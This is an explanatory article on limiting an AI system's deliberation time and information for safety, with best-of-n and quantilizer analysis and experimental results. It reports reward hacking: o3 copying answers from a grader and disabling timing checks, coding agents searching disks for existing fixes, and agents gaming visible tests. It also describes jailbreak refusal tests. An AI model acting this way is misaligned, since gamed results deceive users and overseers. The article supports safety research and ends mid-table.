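# Limiting an AI's time and information: when weaker solutions are safer

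## What does it mean to limit an AI's time or information?

Capability limitation means deliberately weakening an AI system to make it safer. Two of the oldest such proposals are to give the system less time to deliberate and less information to work from. In both cases, the hope is that a weakened system will return a modest, usable solution where a stronger one might return a dangerous one.

Suppose a company asks a capable AI to design a drug for chronic pain, and scores each design by how much pain patients report over a twelve-week trial. With an hour of computation, the system will probably return a variation on a known molecule that works a little better than existing drugs. With a year, it can compare far more molecules, and some harmful ones will score well. For example, a compound might dull pain for twelve weeks but ruin the liver in the second year. The system's knowledge also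 matters. If it knows how regulators read trial data, how doctors prescribe and how patients come to depend on a medicine, it can devise a plan that exploits their behavior, for instance by making the drug hard to give up and the harm hard to trace. A system that knows only chemistry and physiology lacks the knowledge to devise that plan, though it could still find the compound that ruins livers.

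Limiting an AI's time or information can therefore make its solutions safer only if harmful solutions take more searching, or more knowledge, to find than harmless ones. That seems likely for some tasks but not for others. For example, a strong opioid would do very well in a twelve-week pain trial, and thinking of one doesn't take much computation.

### Cutting time and cutting information

Deliberation time is the amount of computation a system may spend on one task before it must answer. The crudest way to restrict it is a time limit, because an hour on a thousand machines allows far more computation than an hour on one. Developers can limit the work more directly by capping tokens, the units of text (each about a short word or part of a word) that a language model reads and writes. They can also cap the number of samples, meaning the candidate answers a system draws before it settles on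 one. In a system that plans by exploring a tree of possible moves, as chess programs do, they can cap the depth of the tree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that drawing many answers and searching trees both improve performance but make each answer more expensive. Companies therefore also have reasons unrelated to safety to limit them.

An agent's deliberation is harder to measure. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside a program that carries out the model's commands, adds the results to the running record, and calls the model again until a reply contains no command. A cap on the tokens in each reply doesn't limit the number of rounds, so limiting an agent's deliberation requires a cap on the whole run.

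Input information is everything a system can draw on, whether it learned it in training, received it with the task or remembers it from earlier tasks. A developer can limit it at any of these points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes two ways to do so in training: filtering dangerous material out of the data before the model learns from it, and "unlearning", which suppresses the knowledge afterwards. At the time of the task, the company in the example could name the protein that the drug should block and leave out the disease, the patients and the market. Between tasks, it could wipe the system's memory. In a 2015 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Eric Drexler proposed combining several of these measures by metering what a system learns and restarting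 it so that it keeps little from one task to the next.

Closing one of these routes does not close the others. Gui tested coding agents on real software bugs and removed the official fixes from the files the agents could see, but a model might still have remembered a fix from code in its training data. Gui counted such recall as legitimate because the model already had the knowledge when the run began. Someone who withholds knowledge for safety also has to account for what the model remembers from training.

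Both limits act on what goes into a solution, while most other safety measures act later or on something else. A developer can restrict what a system may output, by filtering its answers or, at the extreme, allowing only "yes" and "no", and can restrict what it may do by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment with few connections to the outside. The developer can also try to shape the system's goals through training, so that it would not pursue a harmful plan even if it found one. In the drug case, a system that stopped after an hour may never have found the harmful plan. A system that deliberated for a year may well have found it, and if that system can answer only "yes" or "no", this restriction is all that keeps the plan from getting out.

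These limits can overlap. For example, cutting a system off from the internet restricts both what it can do and what it can learn. The *Singapore Consensus* helps distinguish them by treating an AI's autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate quantities. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. Both are easy to control, and the hard cases are systems that combine all three properties. In this scheme, a sandbox lowers autonomy, removing knowledge lowers generality, and capping deliberation is one way to lower intelligence.

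### Reasoning models, proxies and reward hacking

Time limits make sense for language models only because these models can now use extra time to reason. A language model produces text one token at a time and spends a roughly fixed amount of computation on each, so if it has to answer at once, it spends hardly more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps first lets it spend more, and every later token can build on those steps. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, therefore treats the ability to reason as dependent on the computation spent during the interaction, whereas people used to treat it as a fixed property of the trained model.

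At first, users got this effect by asking a model to write down its steps. Reasoning models have it built in. They keep their thinking tokens separate from the tokens of the answer, and developers train them further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score (*Are More Tokens Rational?*, 2026). For DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model from China, the score depended on a correct final answer. A reasoning budget is a cap on the thinking tokens. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens on several models, roughly a few pages of working and a long chapter. A budget limits the amount of working but not its subject, and the written working does not always show how a model actually reached its answer.

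To choose among candidate answers, a system also needs a score. People can seldom measure what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In the drug case, the proxy is twelve weeks of reported pain, while the company's customers want a longer, healthier life with less pain. For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a second model that estimates how good an answer is. The simplest way to use one is best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

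*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) observes that such reward models are "never exact" in practice, but that using them to select answers still brings large gains on reasoning tasks. An imperfect proxy can therefore be useful, but it becomes a problem when selection is severe. Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it hard. For example, longer answers tend to earn higher rewards, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model can therefore raise its measured reward by being verbose. Length may well go along with thoroughness in ordinary answers, but it may go along with padding in answers that training has pushed towards a high score.

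Optimisation pressure is how hard a process selects for the proxy. Keeping the best of a million answers applies far more pressure than keeping the better of two. More deliberation time lets a system press harder on whatever score it has, through more samples, more tokens or a deeper search. Information helps determine which high-scoring solutions the system can reach.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues prefer the term "specification gaming", which they apply to actions that the evaluation scores highly but the developers or users did not intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, describes a clear case. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the running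 test for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation that the timing relied on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time, so ignorance of what the user wanted does not explain the behaviour. METR's explanation is that training had rewarded high scores, and the behaviour carried over to tests that offered no reward.

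Newer models still have this problem. In November 2026, Gui reported that nearly every frontier coding model in the study tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. The amount of reward hacking depends heavily on the task, because some tasks offer no opportunity for it. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which examines the records that AI agents leave of their work, flagged hacking in most runs on a test of calling software functions but found none on a set of competition mathematics problems.

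### Stunting and its dilemma

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) listed limits on time and information among the ways to contain an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They judged that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Two years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named these limits "stunting" and classed them as capability control, the methods that restrict what an AI can do, as opposed to motivation selection, the methods that try to give it acceptable goals. Stunting could mean slow hardware, little memory, or data from a single narrow field such as peptide chemistry.

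Bostrom also saw this difficulty, which the philosopher John Danaher describes as a dilemma in his summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI that is stunted too much is just another piece of "dumb" software, while one that is stunted too little can overcome its handicaps. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, adds that stunting a system may help only until somebody less careful builds one without limits and overtakes it. The guide also raises the possibility that this is too pessimistic, because an AI under control might still be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

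The seriousness of the dilemma depends on whether there is a setting between useless and dangerous. Bostrom was thinking of a superintelligence, for which that range could be very narrow. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes limiting the system to human ability, so that it never exceeds people by several orders of magnitude. The *Singapore Consensus* would match the system to the task. It notes that people often ask chatbots for simple facts, summaries or ideas, which don't require the most intelligent system available. This approach is sensible, and it largely removes the dilemma for such requests. The dilemma remains for tasks like drug design, where people want a strong system because weaker ones have not succeeded.

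### Three questions to ask of any limit

Arguments about stunting tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

A limit may remove a system's ability to do harm or only restrict how the system operates, and developers who argue formally that a system is safe have to specify which. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it, from the weaker claim that it could cause serious harm but operates under a restriction. The weaker claim needs support from outside the system, such as an assurance that nobody will steal or alter the model. A cap on deliberation supports only the weaker claim, because the drug designer is the same system whether it has an hour or a year, and whoever lifts the cap restores the ability. Leaving knowledge out of the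 training data is a better candidate for supporting the stronger claim.

A limit can change which solution a system chooses without reducing its ability. A system that could find the harmful plan in a year may return the harmless molecule after an hour because it has not got any further. Conversely, a heavily weakened system may return the opioid because it came across that first. Testing what a system can do at its best will therefore not show what it will return under the limit.

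*Does the limit hold?* An agent with a cap on each reply may spread its deliberation over many replies. A system that lacks a certain fact may infer it from other facts or go looking for it. Gui's coding agents, for example, had no network connection and no access to later versions of the software. When honest attempts stalled, many of them searched the project's history, then its internal storage, then the rest of the disk, but they did not get past the sandbox.

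## Why would a shorter search give a safer answer?

The case for a time limit assumes that harmful solutions take more searching to find than acceptable ones. Suppose a system draws candidate answers at random, and each draw is acceptable with probability s and harmful with probability h. On average, the first acceptable answer takes 1/s draws and the first harmful one takes 1/h, so the assumption holds whenever h is smaller than s. In the drug case, perhaps one design in ten is a usable variation on a known molecule, and one in ten thousand is a compound that ruins the liver. The company would then wait about ten draws for a usable design and about ten thousand for a harmful one.

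The argument also assumes that harmful answers score higher than acceptable ones. If the usable molecules scored higher, a long search would favor them over the harmful ones, and extra time would make the system safer. If harmful answers were more common than acceptable ones, a short search would tend to find a harmful one first.

### Drawing many answers and keeping the best

Assume that all other draws are useless, and that the proxy ranks harmful answers above acceptable ones and acceptable ones above useless ones. Under best-of-n, the system returns a harmful answer if even one of the n draws is harmful, which happens with probability

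1 − (1 − h)^n.

It returns an acceptable answer if no draw is harmful and at least one is acceptable, which happens with probability

(1 − h)^n − (1 − h − s)^n.

In the remaining cases, every draw is useless. With s = 0.1 and h = 0.0001, as in the drug example, the chances are:

| Draws | Harmful answer | Acceptable answer | Nothing usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65% | 35% |
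| 50 | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 90.5% | almost never |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37% | almost never |

Fifty draws are close to ideal here. The system nearly always succeeds and does harm in about one in two hundred tasks. Success peaks at about 99.2%, with 66 draws. By then the system hardly ever fails to find an answer, so further draws mainly replace acceptable answers with harmful ones.

The limit works this well because acceptable answers are a thousand times more common than harmful ones. If h were 0.01 and s still 0.1, ten draws would give about 10% harm and 59% success, and twenty would give 18% harm and 72% success. No number of draws would make that system both useful and safe. A time limit therefore works only when h is much smaller than s, and whoever sets it needs to know roughly how large each one is.

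However short the search, the ratio of harm to success never falls below h/s. To see why, write a for 1 − h and b for 1 − h − s. Both probabilities then factor into sums of n terms:

harm = h × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1))

success = s × (b^(n−1) + a·b^(n−2) + a²·b^(n−3) + … + a^(n−1))

Each term of the lower sum equals the matching term of the upper sum multiplied by some power of b. Since b is less than 1, the lower sum can't exceed the upper one. The two are equal only when n = 1, and the ratio of harm to success rises with every further draw. In the drug example, there is at least one harmful answer for every thousand acceptable ones. The ratio rises to one for every two hundred at 50 draws, and to 1.7 for every one at 10,000 draws. A short search can come close to the odds of a single random draw, but it can't improve on them.

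### Stopping at the first answer that passes

Many systems stop at the first answer that passes a test instead of comparing answers. Suppose that acceptable and harmful answers both pass and useless ones fail. The first answer to pass is then harmful with probability h/(h + s), which is 0.1% in the drug example, no matter how many draws it took to find. A cap of n draws multiplies the chance of harm and the chance of success by the same factor, 1 − (1 − h − s)^n, so it makes the system give up more often but doesn't change the ratio between them.

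Returning the first usable molecule is also safer than best-of-50, even with no time limit, because it gives a harmful answer a fifth as often. In this model, a long search is dangerous because it compares many answers, and time matters only because it allows more comparison. The drawback of this rule is that the system returns the first usable molecule rather than the best one. The rule also works only if harmful answers are rare among those that pass.

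Programmers use this rule when they let a model rewrite code until it passes the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the code should do. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied false positives, the wrong programs that pass anyway, and pointed out that resampling cannot make them less likely. To find how many attempts are worthwhile, they drew 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a standard set of short coding tasks. They accepted the first program that passed the ordinary tests and checked it against a much larger hidden set. A correct program earned one point, and a false positive lost between zero and eight. Even with no penalty for computation, the best cap was often below ten attempts, and it could be zero for weak models when errors were heavily penalized.

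This can happen even though a cap does not change the odds in the model, because coding problems differ in difficulty. The harder ones take more attempts, and an answer that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a hard problem has s and h both equal to 0.001. Without a cap, the system eventually returns a wrong program half the time. With a cap of ten attempts, it gives up in 98% of cases and returns a wrong program in only 1%. Although the cap makes no individual problem's answer more trustworthy, it makes the system abandon the problems on which its answers are worst, which helps if the user can do without those answers.

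### Mild optimisation

Researchers were looking for ways to limit an AI's search long before it became routine to sample many answers from language models. In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues called this problem "mild optimization" in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted systems that achieve a goal pretty well and then stop, instead of spending more resources on getting the best possible score. One of their examples of the problem is a system that is told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips and then uses every resource it can get to make sure it has made 1,000.

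Engineers already do something similar in two cases. They often stop training a model early, because a model that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. They also limit how many moves ahead a chess program searches when it plays against people, because most people don't enjoy losing every game. In both cases, the engineers' goal (accuracy on new data, or a decent challenge for the player) is hard to write down as a score, so they optimise a cruder score and stop short of the maximum.

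Taylor and colleagues did not expect such measures to last. Many AI systems of the time optimised mildly only because they lacked the resources to do more, and that protection weakens as systems improve. The researchers also considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on a system's inability to come up with a particular strategy, as a time limit on a capable system does. A system with a strong goal and a tight limit also has a reason to acquire more computation. Taylor and colleagues therefore hoped to make mildness part of the system's goal.

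### Quantilizers and the general bounds

Jessica Taylor had already proposed one way to do this, the quantilizer, which picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, illustrates the need for it with a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, the spread of answers that a system gives before any selection. It ranks the answers by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%. Discarding the other 99% and scaling the rest back up makes each remaining answer 100 times as likely, or 1/q times in general. If the average harm from an answer in the base distribution is c, the average harm from the quantilizer's answer is therefore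 at most c/q, as long as no answer has negative harm. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) derives the same bound for the amount by which a proxy overestimates an option. The worst case occurs when all of the overestimation is among the top-ranked options.

Best-of-n has a matching bound. An answer's rank u, between 0 and 1, is the share of base answers that score below it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if no two answers tie, the rank of the winner among n draws has the probability density n·u^(n−1). Since u is at most 1, this density is at most n, compared with 1 at every rank for a single draw. Best-of-n therefore makes any outcome at most n times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This holds for any proxy, even one that ranks the most harmful answers first. In the drug example, the bound on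 the chance of harm at 50 draws is 50 × 0.01%, or 0.5%, which is almost exact. At 10,000 draws the bound is useless because it reaches 100%.

The same density shows how far best-of-n moves from the base distribution as a whole. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the factor by which selection has raised the probability of the answer it returns. That factor is n·u^(n−1), and the average of ln u among winning answers is −1/n, so the divergence is

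ln n − (n − 1)/n.

From 50 to 10,000 draws, the divergence rises from about 2.9 to 8.2. That is less than triple, while the chance of harm in the drug example rises more than a hundredfold. A developer who watches only the divergence could therefore miss a sharp rise in a rare danger.

In the drug example, a quantilizer that picks from the top 2% of answers does harm 0.5% of the time and succeeds otherwise, much like best-of-50. If the top fraction q of answers passes a test, a system that stops at the first passing answer also picks at random from the top q, as a quantilizer does. Its safety comes from where the developer sets the passing threshold, and extra time does not reduce it.

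In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) calculated how much this randomness helps an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. Some states report a false reward. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Suppose that one state in a thousand is corrupt, reporting the full reward of 1 when its true worth is zero. An agent that seeks the highest reported reward may stay in that state permanently and lose nearly all the available reward. The quantilizing agent instead picks at random among all states that report at least 0.968. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are plentiful, so at least 3.2% of states qualify. Since at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent has at most about a 3% chance of landing in one, and its overall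 loss is at most about 6% of the available reward.

Only some kinds of randomness protect an agent in this way. Another of their examples has only two states. One state's reported reward is accurate and slightly below the maximum, while the other's is corrupt and equals the maximum. Nearly every available action leads to the corrupt state, so an agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one will end up there either way. A quantilizer that picks between the states goes to the corrupt one only half the time. Choosing at random among high-scoring plans can also fail, because many of them may earn their score in the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a quantilizer that avoids this problem, but it needs too much data and computation for practical use.

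### The need for a safe base distribution

Best-of-n and quantilizers both multiply the risk in the base distribution, so neither is safe unless that risk is very low. If 1% of a system's unselected answers were harmful, best-of-50 could return a harmful answer about 40% of the time. Even a low risk adds up over many tasks. A system that does harm in 0.5% of tasks will almost certainly do harm at least once in a thousand tasks.

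Taylor and colleagues think the main problem with quantilizers is choosing the base distribution. Random actions from it have to be safe, and random actions from its top 1% have to be likely to solve the task. Meeting both requirements is harder when the task is hard. If only one draw in a million solves the problem, q has to be about one in a million, and the bound then allows a millionfold increase in risk. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also warn that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

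For a language model, the obvious baseline is the model's output before any selection. A model that has only learned to imitate human writing should inherit human habits, and people asked to design a drug seldom respond with an elaborate fraud. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not the scores are deserved. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained against imperfect tests may learn to exploit the tests' weaknesses. Limiting deliberation does not reverse the selection done in training, and after enough of that selection, the harmful answer could be the first one the system draws.

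### Goodhart's law under growing pressure

Harmful answers rank highest in the model only by assumption. Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to expect this under heavy selection. They distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and suggest that these appear roughly in sequence as optimisation grows stronger.

Regressional Goodhart, the mildest kind, requires only a noisy proxy. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a fairly good team, but not as good as the players' height suggests. Likewise, if one molecule has the best trial result, some of its lead probably came from luck, and it will do somewhat worse in the next trial. Causal Goodhart, the next kind, occurs when somebody raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Patients who report little pain tend to sleep well and move around more, but a drug that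 only makes patients indifferent to their pain would not give them those benefits.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection goes beyond the range in which the proxy was correlated with the goal. A good twelve-week result may be a fair sign of a good medicine among familiar painkillers, but the best result among millions of strange compounds may belong to one that destroys the liver. Demski and Garrabrant find this form especially frightening because weak optimisation may give no sign that the proxy is about to fail. Adversarial Goodhart, in which something actively manipulates the proxy, occurs at the highest optimisation pressure. A large enough space of plans is bound to contain some that do this, such as a plan to mislead the regulators, but only a powerful search can find them.

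If this ordering is right, a developer who gradually lengthens a search should see disappointing answers before dangerous ones and could stop in between. But Demski and Garrabrant state the claim informally and don't derive it for any particular kind of task. OpenAI's o3 was already manipulating its proxy on an ordinary programming task when it copied the answer out of METR's grader. The ordering would also make good behaviour in a short search poor evidence about a long one, because the worst effects don't appear at low optimization pressure.

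### What happens as n grows

Best-of-n suits experiments because the experimenter can increase the selection pressure by raising n while holding everything else fixed. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced a design that later experiments followed. They used one reward model to stand in for people's true preferences and trained proxy models on its judgements. They found that selecting harder on a proxy first raised the true score and then lowered it.

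Khalaf and colleagues repeated this design with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and a quarter of the labels were wrong in some runs. In some runs, the true score rose and then collapsed. When a proxy conflicted with the true score throughout, the best policy was not to select at all. In a separate, artificial test, they made the proxy perfect except among the top 5% of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a worse answer. From about 50 draws onwards in this test, a softer rule that sometimes passed over the top-scoring answer earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

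They also state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of true quality, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. This is too broad, because if true quality swings up and down repeatedly as the proxy score approaches its maximum, the average can swing as well. The result does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. The drug model meets this condition, because its answers go from useless to acceptable to harmful. In such cases, a developer could find a safe limit more easily by raising n, watching for the average to change direction and stopping there.

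Accuracy can fall steeply as the search gets longer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, answer each question up to 512 times, and used a reward model to choose among the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On MATH-500, a harder set, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on a selection of difficult reasoning tasks, most of them outside mathematics, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model tended to overrate long, detailed explanations, and a longer search gave it more of them to choose from. In one case, it ranked a wordy calculation with the wrong result first among a thousand answers. In another, it ranked a short, correct answer 976th.

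The decline begins later when the proxy is more accurate. Selecting from n draws makes any answer at most n times as likely, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this can raise the reward model's average squared error by at most a factor of n, and its typical error by at most the square root of n. With 100 draws, a typical error of 0.01 can grow to 0.1. More draws also make it more likely that the pool contains a good answer. The best n balances these two effects, and it is larger for a more accurate reward model. Huang and colleagues add that a developer may have no way of knowing the best n, especially for a single prompt.

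Their experiments support this. They drew 8,192 answers to each GSM8K problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Selecting among these with the weakest of four reward models left accuracy 5.6% below that of a single unselected answer, while the other three brought gains of about 4%, 12% and 13%. With the better reward models, a strict limit on draws would have sacrificed much of the gain.

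All of these tests measured wrong or low-quality answers, such as wrong answers to school mathematics problems, rather than dangerous plans. They support the claim that when a search selects answers by a proxy, the top-ranked ones can be bad. They don't show that the top-ranked answers include dangerous plans, or how rare such plans are.

The experiments also suggest alternatives that constrain how an answer is selected instead of shortening the search. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers. A large prediction error marks an answer as unusual, and their method lowers its score accordingly. On GSM8K this gave 81.1% accuracy at 512 draws, higher than plain best-of-n reached at any number of draws, so even the best cap on draws would have done worse. On the difficult reasoning tasks, the best method was to ignore the reward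 model and pick the most typical answer, which reached 22.9%. Huang and colleagues' rule, which limits how far selection can move from the base distribution, turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of about 1%, though this is too small to be sure it differs from zero.

Unlike the samples in best-of-n, an agent's attempts are not independent. The agent can learn from a failed attempt what the tests check, so the chance of a harmful answer may rise as the search goes on. *SpecBench* (2026) studied coding agents on long programming tasks and measured the gap between their results on the tests they could see and the quality of their programs in realistic use. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it, especially among the worst cases. More steps gave the agents more chances to improve their programs, but also more chances to find tricks that satisfied the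 visible tests. Which effect was larger depended on how well those tests matched real use.

There is also evidence in the other direction. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the program surrounding a language model and selected new versions by a numerical grade. When the researchers tested successive versions on programming tasks for graphics chips, which had played no part in the selection, reward hacking declined from earlier versions to later ones, even though selecting by grade might be expected to favour versions that inflate their grades. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the decline. The system was selecting agents rather than answers, and a more competent agent may have less need to cheat.

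## Does less time to think make language models safer?

In the drug example, extra time is dangerous because the system uses it to compare more designs. A language model usually uses extra time to write one longer chain of steps rather than to compare more finished answers. Some of those steps may check whether a request is acceptable or whether an instruction really came from the user. Cutting the chain short can remove these checks along with any harmful ideas. Less thinking has made models safer in some experiments and less safe in others, depending largely on whether the danger comes from a user's request, an outsider's manipulation or the model itself.

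### How to enforce a reasoning budget

A developer can stop the model when it has used up its budget. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* with budget forcing, a method from Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. When the model's thinking tokens reach the budget, a program inserts the marker that ends the thinking, followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from whatever working it has. If the model produces the marker early, the program replaces it with "Wait" to encourage the model to reason for longer.

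In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also wrote the model's thinking for it. They began its reply with either an empty thinking section or a single prewritten thought that the question needed little thinking. In both settings, the model went straight to its answer.

Training can also teach a model to keep its reasoning to a set length. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) told the model in every training prompt to think for a certain number of tokens, between 0 and 4,000. They rewarded it for a safe response and penalised it for missing the length. A model trained this way can learn to finish its reasoning within the budget, whereas a cutoff may interrupt an argument.

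Commercial models usually offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, or accept a maximum number of thinking tokens. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely several models followed such settings. Models reasoned for longer when asked to think more, but the correlation was modest, and OpenAI's o-series models had no option to turn thinking off. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies don't publish how their budgets work. An effort setting therefore influences how long a model thinks but doesn't strictly limit it, so a developer who needs a guaranteed limit has to add a hard cutoff.

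Some experiments set no budget and instead compare the longer and shorter answers that a model happens to give to the same question. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of changing the budget. A model may write a longer answer because it is struggling with the question, so its longest answers can be its worst even if a larger budget improves its answers overall.

### Refusing harmful requests

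The best evidence for less thinking comes from *SafeChain*. Jiang and colleagues tested six models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller open models to reason like R1. One test, StrongReject, has 310 requests that a model should refuse. The other uses 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to break its rules). Besides the two settings without real thinking, they tried the models' default reasoning and a forced long version, which kept the model thinking until it had tried to stop ten times or had written 10,000 thinking tokens. For three of the models, the table gives the share of responses that an automatic judge rated safe. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

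| Model and test | No thinking | Ready-made thought | Default thinking | Forced long thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, StrongReject | 95.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-1.5B, WildJailbreak | 92.8% | 68.4% | 48.8% | 61.2% |
| R1-8B, StrongReject | 99.7% | 98.1% | 46.6% | 61.3% |
| R1-8B, WildJailbreak | 96.8% | 70.8% | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| R1-70B, StrongReject | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |
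| R1-70B, WildJailbreak | 98.8% | 94.8% | 67.2% | 73.6% |

All six models were safest on both tests with thinking turned off and least safe at the default setting. Forcing them to think for longer than usual also helped, perhaps because it gave them time to reconsider harmful reasoning. The results therefore support turning thinking off, but they provide little evidence about shortening it, because the models did no reasoning of their own in either of the short settings.

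Part of the difference comes from how Jiang and colleagues scored the responses. They used a model called Llama-Guard to score the reasoning and the answer together, so a response could fail for its reasoning alone. When they scored the two parts separately on StrongReject, 22.4% of responses had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer. About 63% of responses had a safe answer, while 41% had both a safe answer and safe reasoning. More than a third of the answers were still unsafe, compared with fewer than one in twenty without thinking, so most of the difference remains when only the answers are counted. Llama-Guard was also fairly reliable, matching human labels on 88% of a sample of 272 responses.

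Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong "instinct" for safety, which reasoning can override. They found that R1-70B was less safe than the Llama model DeepSeek built it from, so learning to reason at length may have weakened earlier safety training that still works when the model skips its reasoning. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek built R1-8B from a version of Llama without such training, and R1-8B did just as well without thinking.

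Wu and colleagues found no such effect when they varied the length of reasoning instead of removing it. They gave open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 45 categories. When they scored only the final answers, refusals hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of requests at every budget. Even the smallest budget allowed 100 tokens of reasoning, so this result is compatible with *SafeChain* if the important change occurs between no thinking and a little thinking.

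When they scored the reasoning instead of the answer, the share of safe results fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the budget grew. They explain this with the same formula as the chance of harm under best-of-n, with tokens in place of draws. For example, if each token of reasoning has a one in ten thousand chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. Whether longer reasoning makes a model less safe can therefore depend on who sees the reasoning. If users can read it, they may see harmful content even when the model correctly refuses at the end. DeepSeek's R1 shows its reasoning, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide theirs.

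Balaji and colleagues found that more thinking improved refusals. They took two small models, of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, that already followed instructions about length, and trained them further on safe reasoning from Jiang and colleagues' dataset. On 60 StrongReject prompts, both models became safer as their reasoning grew from 512 to 3,600 tokens. They may have benefited from more thinking because their training had taught them to use it for safety. The improvement could be smaller than it looks, because the researchers used a version of Llama-Guard both to reward the models in training and to score them afterwards.

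They also tested quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it smaller and faster. At 512 tokens, storing the numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the share of safe responses from 40% to 10%. Storing them in 8 bits lowered it by only 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four of the 60 responses. The 8-bit version of the smaller model was about 50% faster, but using the saved time for more thinking did little for safety. With 2,048 thinking tokens, it took 19 seconds and was slightly less safe than the full-precision version with 1,024, which took 15 seconds. Quantization weakens a model's abilities in general, not just the dangerous ones, and here it also weakened the model's refusals.

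### Harm that a model has to work out

In most of these tests, the model could recognise the harmful request by reading the prompt. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) made this harder by splitting each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. They scattered the fragments through long passages from books, then asked a neutral question that the model could answer only by putting the fragments together.

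Effort made a great difference here. They ran OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b on 900 cases with about 16,000 tokens of text each:

| Effort | Average reasoning, in characters | Safe | Didn't recognise the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
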